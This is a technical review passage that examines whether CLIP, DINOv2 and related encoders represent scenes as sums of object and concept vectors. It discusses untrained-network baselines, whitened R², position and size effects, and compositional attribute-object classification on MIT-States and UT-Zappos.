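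A fit can beat every shuffled version and still be poor. Guo and colleagues predicted the vectors of 278 words from their roots and suffixes, for example "weightily" from "weight", "y" and "ly". The squared error was 39.85 with the real labels and at least 43.91 with shuffled labels. The difference is statistically significant, but the error is only 9% smaller, and the predictions have a cosine similarity of 0.44 to the real word vectors.

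Uselis and colleagues instead estimate the component vectors with the correct labels and permute the vectors only when subtracting them from embeddings to test what a probe can still decode. In the control for objects, a random permutation assigns each object the vector of another, so they might subtract a blue lion's vector from a scene with a red zebra. The permutation for concepts covers colours and animals together, so the vector for lion may replace the vector for red. If probes fail after the correct subtraction but not after the permuted one, subtracting a vector of that size can't by itself explain the failure. In most of their tests, the permuted subtractions impair the probes far less than the correct ones.

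### Untrained networks

Random vectors and shuffled labels both remove any connection between the picture and its embedding, but an untrained network keeps it. This network has the same architecture as the real encoder and receives the same pictures or captions, but its weights are still at their random initial values. Any additive structure in its embeddings must come from the inputs and the architecture, so this is the baseline that shows what training adds.

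The next table gives its scores for scenes rebuilt from object vectors, alongside the R² expected from random vectors. Where there are two values, the first is for vectors that ignore position and the second is for position-specific ones. The random-vector values for captions assume 100 objects and 10,000 scenes.

| Scenes | Random vectors, R² (calculated) | Untrained network, R² | Retrieval | Probing |
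|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| PUG:SPARE images | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| CLEVR and CLEVR-2D images | 0.04 / 0.08 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

In an untrained network, sums of object vectors reproduce about half of the variance among PUG:SPARE embeddings, and a probe finds both animals in 90% of the sums. Uselis and colleagues got a probing accuracy of 71% on the untrained network's real image embeddings and 60% on its caption embeddings, compared with 82% for the sums. The probing score for rebuilt scenes is therefore a poor way to tell trained encoders from untrained ones, because a trained encoder can't score much higher than 0.90 and part of that score comes from the averaging.

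Uselis and colleagues don't explain why the untrained scores are so high. The images themselves suggest a reason, although this is an inference and not a reported finding. Take a fixed background b and two objects A and B that do not overlap. Write p(A) for the picture with A alone and p(A, B) for the picture with both. Each pixel shows either the background or one of the objects, so

p(A, B) = b + [p(A) − b] + [p(B) − b].

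The picture p(A, B) is already a sum of a background and one part per object. Any linear map L preserves sums, so the "embedding" L p(A, B) would be exactly additive whatever the entries of L. Raw pixels did well for the same reason in the parallelogram test of Xie and colleagues when the objects in a scene didn't overlap. The argument holds only if each object stays in its place, because a zebra on the left changes different pixels than a zebra on the right. This is consistent with the observation that position-specific vectors do better.

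Objects that stand apart in a scene cover different patches of the network's input. If the output of an untrained network is close to an average of separate contributions from the patches, it will be nearly additive over objects, even if each contribution is a nonlinear function of its patch. Shadows, overlaps and the mixing of information between patches make the sum less exact, which may be why R² is near 0.5 and not near 1. The same applies to captions, where each object has its own words.

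Guo and colleagues found a comparable result for sentences when they applied their test to BERT, an older language model, at several points in its training. Before training, the cosine similarity between prediction and truth was 0.9884 with real labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones, so the labels made practically no difference. By the end of training, the values were 0.9538 and 0.9094, and they conclude that the additive structure emerges from training. Their retrieval scores weaken this conclusion. The right combination was already among the nearest five in 44% of cases before training, compared with 48% at the end of training and 5.6% for random guessing. An untrained BERT gives all sentences nearly the same embedding, which keeps cosine similarity high even with shuffled labels, but the tiny differences between embeddings are evidently informative. R² would have avoided this problem because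 it measures errors relative to how much the embeddings vary.

To express what a trained encoder adds, one can relate its improvement to the room that the untrained network leaves:

gain = (R² trained − R² untrained) / (1 − R² untrained)

On PUG:SPARE with position-specific vectors, CLIP's image encoder has an R² of 0.84 and the untrained network 0.53. The gain is (0.84 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.66, so the share of variance the sums miss is about two thirds smaller for CLIP (16%) than for the untrained network (47%). The gain is a fairer scale than R² alone because an encoder no better than an untrained one scores 0. The difference of 0.31 in R² is not the share of additive structure that CLIP learned, since the two values describe different sets of embeddings and training may have replaced the initial structure altogether.

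Uselis and colleagues give no untrained baseline for many of their results. They report one for reconstruction on captions and PUG:SPARE, but not on CLEVR or CLEVR-2D. They also give none for any of the tests that swap one object for another, for the removal of components on CLEVR and CLEVR-2D, or for the scenes with three objects. For a set of more natural-looking images made with an image generator, they report only the chance rate. These gaps matter most for CLEVR and CLEVR-2D, whose simple shapes on a plain background are closest to the pictures in the pixel argument. An untrained network might well score higher there than on PUG:SPARE. DINOv2 has no untrained counterpart on any of the datasets, so readers can compare it only with the untrained version of CLIP's encoder, which uses larger patches.

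### R² on the directions that matter

Plain R² gives most weight to the directions in which embeddings vary most, and it counts all variation the labels don't cover as error. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh correct for both in a study of single-object images, where they fit each embedding with a sum of concept vectors.

They first train a linear probe for every concept and project the embeddings onto the directions that the probes use. This discards information that doesn't help distinguish the concept values. They then whiten the result by rotating the coordinates to make them uncorrelated and dividing each by its standard deviation. Every remaining direction now has the same variance, so R² is the average of how well the sums fit in each direction. The order matters because without the projection, whitening would give directions that contain only noise the same weight as the others.

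In the four-picture example, whitening raises R² slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95, because the first coordinate fits perfectly and now counts for more. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh give two-dimensional examples with much larger effects. In one, the embeddings contain no information about the second of two concepts. Plain R² is still 0.991, because the first concept accounts for almost all of the variance. After whitening, R² is 0.564, close to one half, because the sums fit one of the two directions and mostly fail on the other. In another example, noise affects the second direction, and whitening lowers R² from 0.813 to 0.509. If the fit is perfect, R² is 1 with or without whitening.

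This measure was applied to many versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, using three sets of images: simple flat shapes (dSprites), camera images of real objects in controlled positions (MPI3D) and rendered animals (PUG-Animal). The trained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6. An untrained network with the architecture of a large CLIP model scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the images. Although these ranges overlap slightly, every trained encoder scored higher than the untrained network on each set of images. The fit has at most 134 free parameters, and each set contains between 39,168 and 180,000 images, so the flexibility of the fit explains very little of the untrained network's score.

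These values can't be compared directly with the 0.84 for CLIP on PUG:SPARE, because the images, the component vectors and the measure are all different. They therefore don't show that concepts fit worse than objects. The projection also depends on how the probes are trained. As they are trained on a larger share of the combinations, the projected R² rises, levels off, and then jumps when the share approaches 100%. The ranking of the encoders stays the same throughout, so the measure is more reliable for comparing encoders than for estimating how additive any one of them is.

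On a fourth set, ImageNet-AO, the untrained network scored below 0.1. Each image in this set is labelled with an adjective and a noun, and many of the possible pairs never occur, so Uselis, Dittadi and Oh estimated the vectors by regression instead of averaging. With 80 adjectives, 80 nouns and 3,243 images, random vectors should score about 158/3,242 ≈ 0.05, so the untrained network itself contributes little to the score. The images have no common background and no fixed places for objects, so a low score is what we would expect if the pixel argument is right. The result is only weak support for that argument, however, because the probe directions on this set came from the text encoder, and an untrained text encoder's directions have no particular connection to what the images show.

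## Do scene embeddings split into object vectors?

Uselis and colleagues found that sums of object vectors account for 75% to 92% of the variance among embeddings of two-object scenes. The table below gives their results for trained encoders. The first R² value is for vectors that ignore position, and the second is for position-specific vectors, which the retrieval and probing scores also use.

| Encoder | Scenes | R² | Retrieval | Probing |
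|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| CLIP | PUG:SPARE | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | CLEVR | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CLIP | CLEVR-2D | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| DINOv2 | PUG:SPARE | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 | CLEVR | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| DINOv2 | CLEVR-2D | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

On PUG:SPARE, CLIP and DINOv2 both have R² values well above the untrained network's 0.47 / 0.53. The additive model fits DINOv2's embeddings at least as well as CLIP's on every set of images, so an image encoder's embeddings can become roughly additive over objects without caption training.

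Position matters most on PUG:SPARE. Giving each animal a separate vector for each position raises CLIP's R² from 0.75 to 0.84, which removes over a third of the error. A zebra on the left and a zebra on the right therefore contribute somewhat different vectors, contrary to the strict version of level one. On CLEVR-2D, R² rises by only 0.02 for CLIP and 0.01 for DINOv2. The 23 extra free parameters would raise it by about 0.01 even if the remaining error were random, so these images show hardly any sign of a position effect. The order in which the dataset lists two flat shapes may also have little to do with where they appear in the picture.

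### Why DINOv2 fits better but retrieves worse

DINOv2 has a higher R² than CLIP on all three sets of images but a lower retrieval score, which can happen because retrieval also depends on how close the wrong scenes are.

Suppose that shape and colour each contribute 4 units to the variance among an encoder's embeddings and the residuals contribute 2. R² is then 8/10 = 0.8. In a second encoder, shape contributes 16 units, colour 1 and the residuals 2, so R² rises to 17/19 ≈ 0.89. But the residual variance is now twice the colour variance, up from half in the first encoder. The scene closest to each of the second encoder's sums will nearly always have the right shapes, but it will often have a wrong colour.

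DINOv2 seems to resemble the second encoder. When Uselis and colleagues projected its embeddings to two dimensions, objects with different shapes were far apart and objects with similar colours were close together. Wagner and Harmeling (2025), in *Object-Aware DINO (Oh-A-Dino)*, found a similar imbalance in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, when they used its features to search collections of multi-object images for pictures similar to a query image. The ten best matches agreed well with the query in shape and size but poorly in colour and material. For example, the top match for one query contained the right object but in a different colour.

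DINOv2's embeddings do contain colour information, however. On CLEVR, linear probes recognise the colours and shapes in 99% of cases and find both objects in 92% of scenes, almost the same as for CLIP (100% and 93%). Unlike cosine similarity, a probe can give a large weight to a direction in which the embeddings vary little. Uselis and colleagues don't report which wrong scenes the retrieval test returned, so it is a guess that DINOv2's extra errors are mostly errors of colour.

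### Three objects, occlusion and generated images

Uselis and colleagues also tested scenes with three objects. They name no encoder for these results, which presumably come from CLIP.

| Three-object scenes | R² | Retrieval | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| CLEVR-2D | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| CLEVR | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| CLEVR with occlusion | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

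R² is lower for three objects than for two in every case. The lower retrieval scores are harder to interpret, because 24 objects form 13,824 ordered triples but only 576 pairs, so a sum may have many more wrong scenes near it. Uselis and colleagues don't say how many of the triples they rendered. Probing is also stricter, because all three objects must score higher than every absent one. A probe that finds both objects in 96% of two-object CLEVR scenes finds each object about 98% of the time. At that rate, it would find all three objects in 94% of three-object scenes, close to the actual 93%. By the same reasoning, the captions and CLEVR-2D should reach about 98%, so their scores of 86% and 82% show a loss that the stricter test doesn't explain.

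When objects partly hide one another, retrieval falls from 0.76 to 0.65, but R² falls only from 0.72 to 0.70. This is mild evidence that CLIP's additivity doesn't come mainly from the pixels. Pixels add up only where objects don't overlap, so if they were the main source, occlusion should have lowered R² more. How much more depends on how much of each object was hidden.

Koishigarina and colleagues added more objects to CLEVR scenes and trained linear probes on the real embeddings rather than on constructed sums. The probes predicted a given object's properties with an accuracy of about 0.9 for images with two objects, declining gradually to about 0.6 for the most crowded images. For captions, accuracy stayed above 0.8. They suggest that accuracy is higher for captions because each object has its own tokens, whereas the pixels of different objects overlap in images.

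Some of the difficulty with many objects would exist even in a perfectly additive encoder. The sum of k perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine similarity of 1/√k to each of them, which is 0.71 for two objects, 0.5 for four and 0.35 for eight. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports a similar decline on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The more objects a photograph contained, the less similar its embedding was to the text label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the similarity was no higher than for images of random noise. This decline makes it hard to find an object in a crowded scene by comparing the scene with a label, but it is not evidence against additivity.

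The most realistic images in the study are 625 pictures that Uselis and colleagues call "natural images" but made with Google's image generator Gemini Nano Banana 2. Each is styled as a studio product photo of two objects with printed patterns, such as a striped mug next to a floral vase. Five kinds of object and five patterns give 25 patterned objects and 25 × 25 = 625 scenes. Sizes, colours and the exact form of each pattern vary from picture to picture.

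The sum of two object vectors was closest to the correct picture in 54% of cases, compared with 0.16% for a random guess. This comparison is too generous because each picture is included in both of the averages that make up its sum. By the earlier rough calculation, this overlap alone would give random vectors a retrieval score of about 85% on the CLEVR grid, which is almost the same size. How much of the 54% it explains is unknown. In an easier version with four candidates, the sums identified the correct scene 81% of the time. One of the three wrong candidates had the same objects and patterns in a different combination, and the other two were random.

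### Objects and their backgrounds

A photograph also has a background, which the sums for CLEVR treat as part of the mean because it never changes. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, asked whether an embedding splits into one vector for the object and one for the background. They pasted random objects from COCO onto random scenes from Places365, a collection of photographs of places, to make 300,000 composites. They then embedded the object alone, the background alone and the composite, scaled all three embeddings to length 1, and computed

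S = cos(v(composite), v(object) + v).

An S of 1 means that the composite's embedding points in exactly the same direction as the sum. The average scores for encoders of the "base" size were:

| Encoder | Training | S |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | images with captions | 0.91 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-21K classifier | images with category labels | 0.75 |
| MAE | images alone | 0.73 |
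| ImageNet-1K classifier | images with category labels | 0.72 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 0.66 |

Larger models gave almost the same values. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that encoders trained with captions are especially additive. DINOv2 came last here, although it had a slightly higher R² than CLIP in the two-object tests.

The measure itself explains at least part of the contradiction, because it doesn't subtract the mean embedding. Suppose that any two embeddings of an encoder have a cosine similarity of c, whatever the pictures show. There is then no additive structure at all, but

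S = 2c / √(2 + 2c),

which for c = 0.8 is 1.6/√3.6 ≈ 0.84. That is higher than CLIP's score. To reach the scores of SigLIP 2, CLIP and DINOv2 in this way, c would have to be about 0.88, 0.77 and 0.59. Zaazou and Thomas themselves mention that the embeddings of natural images occupy only "a narrow cone", so the ranking may largely reflect how narrow each encoder's cone is.

S can also be high when the encoder misses one of the parts. If the encoder doesn't register the pasted object, the composite gets the same embedding as the background, and S = √((1 + r)/2), where r is the cosine similarity between object and background. This is 0.71 even if r is 0, and 0.95 if r is 0.8. R² would reveal this failure, because the object vectors in the sums would not help predict the embeddings. A fairer version of S would subtract the mean from all three embeddings, or compare each score with the score for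 a wrong object and a wrong background.

There may still be a real difference between the encoders. Zaazou and Thomas take their object vectors from separate pictures, whereas the R² values above use averages over the scenes themselves. Vectors from single-object pictures also worked less well for DINOv2 than for CLIP when Uselis and colleagues used them to edit scene embeddings. DINOv2's scene embeddings could be additive while its embedding of an isolated object differs from what that object contributes to a scene.

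Zaazou and Thomas used the idea to train encoders to disregard backgrounds. They pasted an object onto many random backgrounds, averaged the embeddings of the composites and scaled the average to length 1. If the embeddings are additive, this "anchor" consists of the object's vector plus the average background vector, which is the same for all objects. They trained the encoder to map the object to its anchor whatever the background. They tested the retrained encoders on Waterbirds, a benchmark of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water and land. In the hardest version, every bird in the training set has its typical background, so a classifier can succeed in training by looking only at the background. The retrained encoders still classified over 90% of the birds correctly in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

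This success is not evidence for additivity, because averaging over random backgrounds also cancels any interaction between object and background, which averages to zero by definition. The anchor would therefore be largely free of the background's influence even in an encoder that was far from additive.

### Unequal contributions

The sum u(red cube) + u(blue sphere) gives both objects the same weight in every scene, even if the cube fills most of the picture. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tested whether an object's size affects the embedding. They rendered scenes from 72 kinds of everyday object, with one object larger than the rest, and compared each scene's embedding with embeddings of single-object pictures. For two-object scenes, the nearest single-object picture showed the larger object in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the version of CLIP or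 SigLIP.

These percentages exaggerate the difference in weight. If the scene's embedding were 0.55 times one object's vector plus 0.45 times the other's, the first object's vector would still be the nearest almost every time. Linear classifiers are more informative because they can detect an object with a small weight. Abbasi and colleagues trained one to identify the larger object and another to identify the smaller. The classifier for the larger object was right at least 99.6% of the time, and the one for the smaller object only 26% to 42%. Guessing among 72 objects would be right 1.4% of the time, so the embeddings contain some information about the smaller object, but much less than about the larger one.

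The imbalance is smaller in photographs. The largest object was the nearest match in 37% to 44% of COCO pictures with four objects, compared with at least 60% of the rendered scenes with four objects. Equal weights would give 25%.

A weighted sum describes such embeddings better:

f(x) ≈ f̄ + w₁ u(o₁) + w₂ u(o₂)

where f̄ is the mean embedding and the weights depend on the picture. R² is not very sensitive to the difference. Suppose the weights are 1 + d and 1 − d, with chance deciding which object gets the larger one, and the embeddings are otherwise perfectly additive. Sums with equal weights then have an R² of 1/(1 + d²). With d = 0.5, one object counts three times as much as the other, and R² is still 0.8. The values of 0.75 to 0.88 for images therefore leave room for large differences in weight. They support the claim that an object contributes a similar direction to every scene better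 than the claim that it contributes an identical vector.

Size probably matters because of how these encoders form the embedding. Many take it from an extra token, the class token, which collects information from the image patches and gives each patch a weight, called attention. A larger object covers more patches. In 8,000 rendered scenes with one large and two small objects, Abbasi and colleagues found that the large object received more of the class token's attention in total. They also argue on theoretical grounds that training doesn't correct the imbalance. When captions contain many independent details, an encoder can leave out a few and still identify the right caption, so CLIP's training objective hardly penalises the omission.

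An object's position in the image also affects CLIP's accuracy. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 CLIP-family models on photographs of an object on, under or beside a table or chair. The models chose from four descriptions: the object, the furniture, both, or something unrelated. The standard small CLIP model correctly chose "both" for 62.9% of the photographs when the object was on the furniture, and thus near the centre of the image, but for only 31.9% when it was beside or under the furniture. All 17 models did worse when the object was off-centre, by between 17.5 and 56 percentage points.

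Objects under a table may also be harder to see, so Chew and colleagues ran a second test to isolate the effect of position. They placed one small picture on a textured background, either in the central cell of a grid or in the outer ring. The two models whose results they plot were less accurate in the outer ring at every picture size. Competition between objects can't be the reason, since there was only one object.

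Chew and colleagues' claim that off-centre objects "vanish" from the embedding goes beyond their evidence. They approximate an embedding by a weighted sum of text embeddings of single words, using a method that favours sums with few words. For a photograph of a dog and a table, "dog" had a weight of 0.034 when the dog was in the centre and dropped off the list of top words when it was at the edge. But this method sets small weights to exactly zero, so a word can drop off the list even if a linear probe could still detect the object. Their attention maps suggest a milder conclusion, that much of the loss happens when the encoder combines the patches into one vector. The class token's attention was concentrated on the centre, while patch tokens also attended to objects near the edge.

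Khajuria, Dias and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a wider range of encoders, including DINO and DINOv2, in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024). They trained linear probes to tell apart similar objects in COCO photographs, such as a cat from a dog as the main object and a chair from a couch as the secondary one. The class token represented main objects well but background objects poorly in every encoder except a large version of CLIP, which represented both well. Tokens from the object's own patches held more information about it. The encoders trained with captions kept more information about several objects at once than one trained to classify images, perhaps because a caption often mentions more than one thing. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) gives a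 few visual examples of the same problem. When a plane, motorcycle or bus dominates a photograph, the regions that CLIP associates with the word "person" are often unrelated to where the person is.

A caption's embedding tends to reflect the first object mentioned more than later ones. Abbasi and colleagues embedded captions of the form "X and Y" and found that the nearest single-object caption named the first object in 59% to 71% of cases. SBERT and SimCSE, two sentence encoders trained only on text, slightly favoured the last object in captions with four, so not all text encoders share this tendency. Abbasi and colleagues attribute it to the training data. In a sample of 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION, which is often used to train versions of CLIP, the largest object usually came early in the caption. The image encoder's bias towards large objects could therefore lead the text encoder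 to favour early ones during training. Consistent with this explanation, the bias grew as a model's training went from 2 to 10 billion examples.

The order in which a caption names objects can decide whether CLIP matches an image to the right caption. Abbasi and colleagues paired each correct caption with one that replaced an object in the image with an absent one. OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 99.6% of the time when the correct caption began with the largest object and the wrong one began with the absent object. When these objects came last, it chose correctly 52.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with longer captions. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of a description made Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on long captions, 9.7% less accurate at finding the right image.

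A modest difference in weight between the first and second objects in a caption helps to reconcile these strong effects with the small rise in R², from 0.90 to 0.92, when vectors are position-specific. If the first object always has the weight 1 + d and the second 1 − d, position-specific vectors capture the difference completely, while vectors that ignore position miss it and have an R² that is 1/(1 + d²) times as large. A ratio of 0.90/0.92 then gives d ≈ 0.15, or weights of about 1.15 and 0.85. Even with weights this close, a test that looks only for the nearest object will usually return the first one.

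## Do object vectors split into concept vectors?

An object vector is an average over scenes, so the red zebra's vector need not resemble those of other red animals or other zebras. Level two of the hypothesis is that it does, because it is roughly a vector for red plus a vector for zebra. Uselis and colleagues tested this on captions and on PUG:SPARE by rebuilding the object vectors from concept vectors, and then whole scenes from the concept vectors of both objects. The table gives R², first for vectors that ignore position and then for position-specific ones. The last column repeats the results for sums of object vectors.

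| Encoder and scenes | Objects from concepts | Scenes from concepts | Scenes from objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| Untrained, captions | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.69 |
| CLIP, PUG:SPARE | 0.35 / 0.83 | 0.30 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.84 |
| Untrained, PUG:SPARE | 0.25 / 0.57 | 0.14 / 0.34 | 0.47 / 0.53 |

With position-specific vectors, colour and animal together reproduce 83% of the variance among CLIP's object vectors for images. The untrained network reaches 57%, so training removes about 60% of the unexplained variance. For captions, CLIP reaches 90% and the untrained network 80%, so training removes half of the unexplained variance.

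These values are somewhat inflated, because each coordinate's fit has 19 parameters and only 96 object vectors. Leaving each object vector out of its own fit would lower CLIP's R² for images from 0.83 to about 0.74 and the untrained network's from 0.57 to about 0.33, so CLIP's advantage would grow.

The untrained network's score for captions is unsurprising, since "red" and "zebra" are separate words. In images, colour and animal share the same pixels, but these pixels are still partly additive. Take an animal in a flat colour c on a background b, and let m be 1 on the pixels that the animal covers and 0 elsewhere. The picture is then

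b + m × (c − b),

which multiplies the silhouette by the colour instead of adding the two. But wherever the silhouettes of different animals overlap, m is 1 for all of them, and changing the colour changes those pixels by the same amount whatever the animal. This may be why the untrained network does fairly well on images but less well than on captions.

The gap between the last two columns is the share of scene variance that comes from interactions between the properties of one object. With position-specific vectors, it is 0.13 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.08 for its text encoder. If the embeddings were random, the extra free parameters of the object vectors would produce a gap of only about 0.02 on PUG:SPARE, so most of the 0.13 comes from real interactions.

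The gap is smaller for scenes with three objects. Concept sums have an R² of 0.83 for captions, 0.67 for CLEVR and CLEVR-2D, and 0.65 for CLEVR with occlusion, 0.03 to 0.06 below the object sums. Uselis and colleagues give no untrained baseline for these scenes, and no concept-level R² for DINOv2 on any scenes.

### The effect of position

Uselis and colleagues conclude that "concepts explain most scene variance". For images, only the position-specific value, 0.71, supports this conclusion; the other value is 0.30.

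The difference matters because position-specific concept vectors record where each concept appears. They represent a red zebra on the left and a blue lion on the right as the sum of vectors for red on the left, zebra on the left, blue on the right and lion on the right. Swapping the two colors changes the sum, even though the scene still contains the same four concepts. Uselis and colleagues describe the 71% as the share that a "bag-of-concepts" explains, but a bag has no positions, so the matching value in their table is 30%.

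The obvious explanation for the drop is that CLIP represents red on the left differently from red on the right. A shared vector for red has to average the two, which loses whatever differs between them. However, this effect is too small to account for the drop. Let d be half the difference between an object's vectors for the two positions. It splits into a colour part, an animal part and an interaction part, and on a complete grid their mean squared lengths add up:

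mean ‖d‖² = mean ‖d(colour)‖² + mean ‖d(animal)‖² + mean ‖d(interaction)‖²

Sharing object vectors between positions loses all three parts, and costs 0.84 − 0.75 = 0.09 of the scene variance. Sharing concept vectors loses only the first two, so it should cost no more than 0.09. The best position-free concept vectors should therefore have an R² of at least 0.62, about twice the reported value. (The missing combinations in PUG:SPARE should change these numbers by only a few hundredths.)

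Most of the drop must then come from how Uselis and colleagues estimated the position-free concept vectors. They don't describe their method in enough detail to find the cause. The untrained image network has the same problem, with a drop of 0.20 for concepts but only 0.06 for objects. Both text encoders stay within the limit. The R² of −0.03 for concept sums on random embeddings also suggests a problem with the estimation, because a least-squares fit can't score below 0 on its own data when it could always use the mean alone.

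If the position-specific values are correct, concepts probably account for most of the variance in CLIP's embeddings of these images, even without position. But the published value of 0.30 doesn't show this, and someone would need to recompute it.

### Classifying photographs with ideal words

Most studies of single-object photographs test whether concept vectors are good enough for naming what a picture shows, rather than whether object vectors split into them. These studies often use two datasets, MIT-States and UT-Zappos. Each photograph in MIT-States is labelled with one of 115 attributes and one of 245 objects, such as a rusty bucket or mossy roots. UT-Zappos has photographs of shoes, each labelled with one of 16 materials and one of 12 types of shoe.

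The usual way to classify such a photograph with CLIP is to compare its embedding with a caption for every possible pair. For MIT-States this takes 115 × 245 = 28,175 captions. In 2023, Trager and colleagues replaced them with 360 ideal words, one for each attribute and object, which they obtained by averaging the caption embeddings. The dot product of an image with a sum of two vectors is the sum of its dot products with each, so one can pick the best attribute and the best object separately. They also tried captions that name only the attribute or only the object. The accuracies were:

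| Vectors compared with the image | MIT-States: pair | attribute | object | UT-Zappos: pair | attribute | object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for every pair | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| Captions for single concepts | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

On MIT-States, ideal words do better than the captions they come from. Averaging removes the interaction between attribute and object, so for these photographs the interaction seems to have hurt accuracy more than it helped. On UT-Zappos, removing it slightly lowers accuracy on pairs. In both datasets, attributes are much harder to predict than objects and are the main reason so few pairs are correct.

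The sums can classify images well even when they are not close to the original embeddings. Trager and colleagues prove that replacing caption embeddings with sums leaves the prediction for an image unchanged if the attribute that fits the image best is the same whichever object the caption names, and the object that fits best is the same whichever attribute it names. This condition is fairly weak, because interactions between attribute and object can be any size as long as they don't change which attribute or object fits best.

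An extreme case shows how far apart the two properties can be. Suppose a photograph has a score of 1 with its correct caption and 0 with the other 28,174. The best additive approximation reproduces only

(114 + 244) / 28,174 ≈ 1.3%

of the variance among these scores. Yet the correct attribute still has the highest average score, and so does the correct object, so classification with the averages is perfect. The reverse can happen as well, as in the earlier example with an R² of 0.991 and no information about the second concept.

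Classification accuracy and R² therefore support different claims. High accuracy shows that the "rusty" vector is more similar to embeddings of rusty things than other attribute vectors are, while R² measures how much of a rusty bucket's embedding the sum of the "rusty" and "bucket" vectors accounts for.

### Concept vectors from images

The ideal words of 2023 came from captions, where the attribute and the object are already separate words. *Not Only Text* tests concept vectors averaged from the embeddings of labelled photographs. Its classifier adds an attribute vector and an object vector for each candidate pair, then assigns a new photograph to the pair whose sum is nearest. Some test photographs show pairs absent from the training photographs. The classifier chooses from a fixed list of pairs, which is easier than choosing among all 28,175 possible pairs.

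| Dataset | Vectors from | Attribute | Object | Unseen pairs | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-Zappos | Captions | 24.1% | 58.3% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| UT-Zappos | Photographs | 36.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% | 29.3% |
| MIT-States | Captions | 33.0% | 52.1% | 45.3% | 26.3% |
| MIT-States | Photographs | 28.1% | 45.3% | 36.1% | 23.4% |

The harmonic mean combines the accuracies on seen and unseen pairs and is low if either is low. It can be far below the reported accuracy on unseen pairs, because researchers usually add a bonus to the scores of unseen pairs and report each measure at the bonus that maximizes it.

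Sums of image vectors clearly beat captions on shoes but lose on MIT-States. Captions may do worse on shoes because CLIP has learned little about what "nubuck" or "hair calf" look like, so examples help more than words. The loss on MIT-States is more notable because the image vectors have the advantage of thousands of labelled photographs, whereas the captions use none. Still, the sums identify over a third of the unseen pairs, so an attribute vector is useful with objects that were not included in its average.

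Captions also had a small influence on the image vectors, because Berasi and colleagues gave more weight to photographs that matched their captions well. With equal weights, the harmonic mean falls only slightly, to 29.0% on UT-Zappos and 22.9% on MIT-States. The structure is therefore in the image embeddings, although CLIP learned those embeddings from captions.

Berasi and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion to generate images from some of the sums. The results suggest that the vector for "boat" includes water and the one for "inflated" includes roundness. The sum of the "tiger" and "horse" vectors produced something close to a zebra. Averaging over photographs would be expected to cause such distortions, since boats in photographs are nearly always on water. A classifier can tolerate them and may even benefit, but they make the vectors poorly suited to composing a scene such as a boat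 in a desert.

### Scoring attributes and objects separately

In October 2026, Vaish and colleagues asked whether one needs to build the sums at all. They compare the photograph with each attribute vector and each object vector, then add the two cosine similarities:

score(attribute, object) = cos(t, v(attribute)) + cos(t, v(object)),

where t is the photograph's embedding relative to the mean, in the tangent space for curved embeddings. In this test every attribute–object pair is a candidate, however implausible, so accuracies are much lower than with a fixed list.

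They tested two versions of CLIP, DINOv2, and two encoders with a hyperbolic embedding space, MERU and HyCoCLIP. A hyperbolic space has much more room far from its origin than a flat one, which suits hierarchies: general concepts can lie near the origin and specific ones further out. The harmonic means for MIT-States, in percent, were:

| Encoder | Captions for pairs | Captions for single concepts | Sums of image vectors | Separate image vectors |
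|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 8.0 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| CLIP, base | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| MERU, base | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| HyCoCLIP, base | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| DINOv2, large | 3.0 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 8.2 |

Separate scoring beats the sums for all five encoders. It also beats them on VAW-CZSL, a harder dataset with 440 attributes and 541 objects, where no method scores above 2.2%, and on Clothing16K, a much easier dataset of clothing photographs. On Clothing16K, the large CLIP scores 92.2% with separate vectors and 58.8% with sums. Vaish and colleagues conclude that unseen pairs can be recognised without building a vector for each pair.

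That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't show that adding the vectors is a mistake. With plain dot products the two methods would be identical, as they are for ideal words. The differences therefore come from the scaling and from the mean embedding, which the pair vectors include and separate scoring leaves out. Cosine similarity scales every concept vector to the same length, so attributes and objects count equally. In a sum, the longer vector, probably the object's, dominates. On MIT-States, the object vectors correlate with the vectors for whole pairs at 0.83 to 0.90, compared with 0.51 to 0.53 for the attribute vectors.

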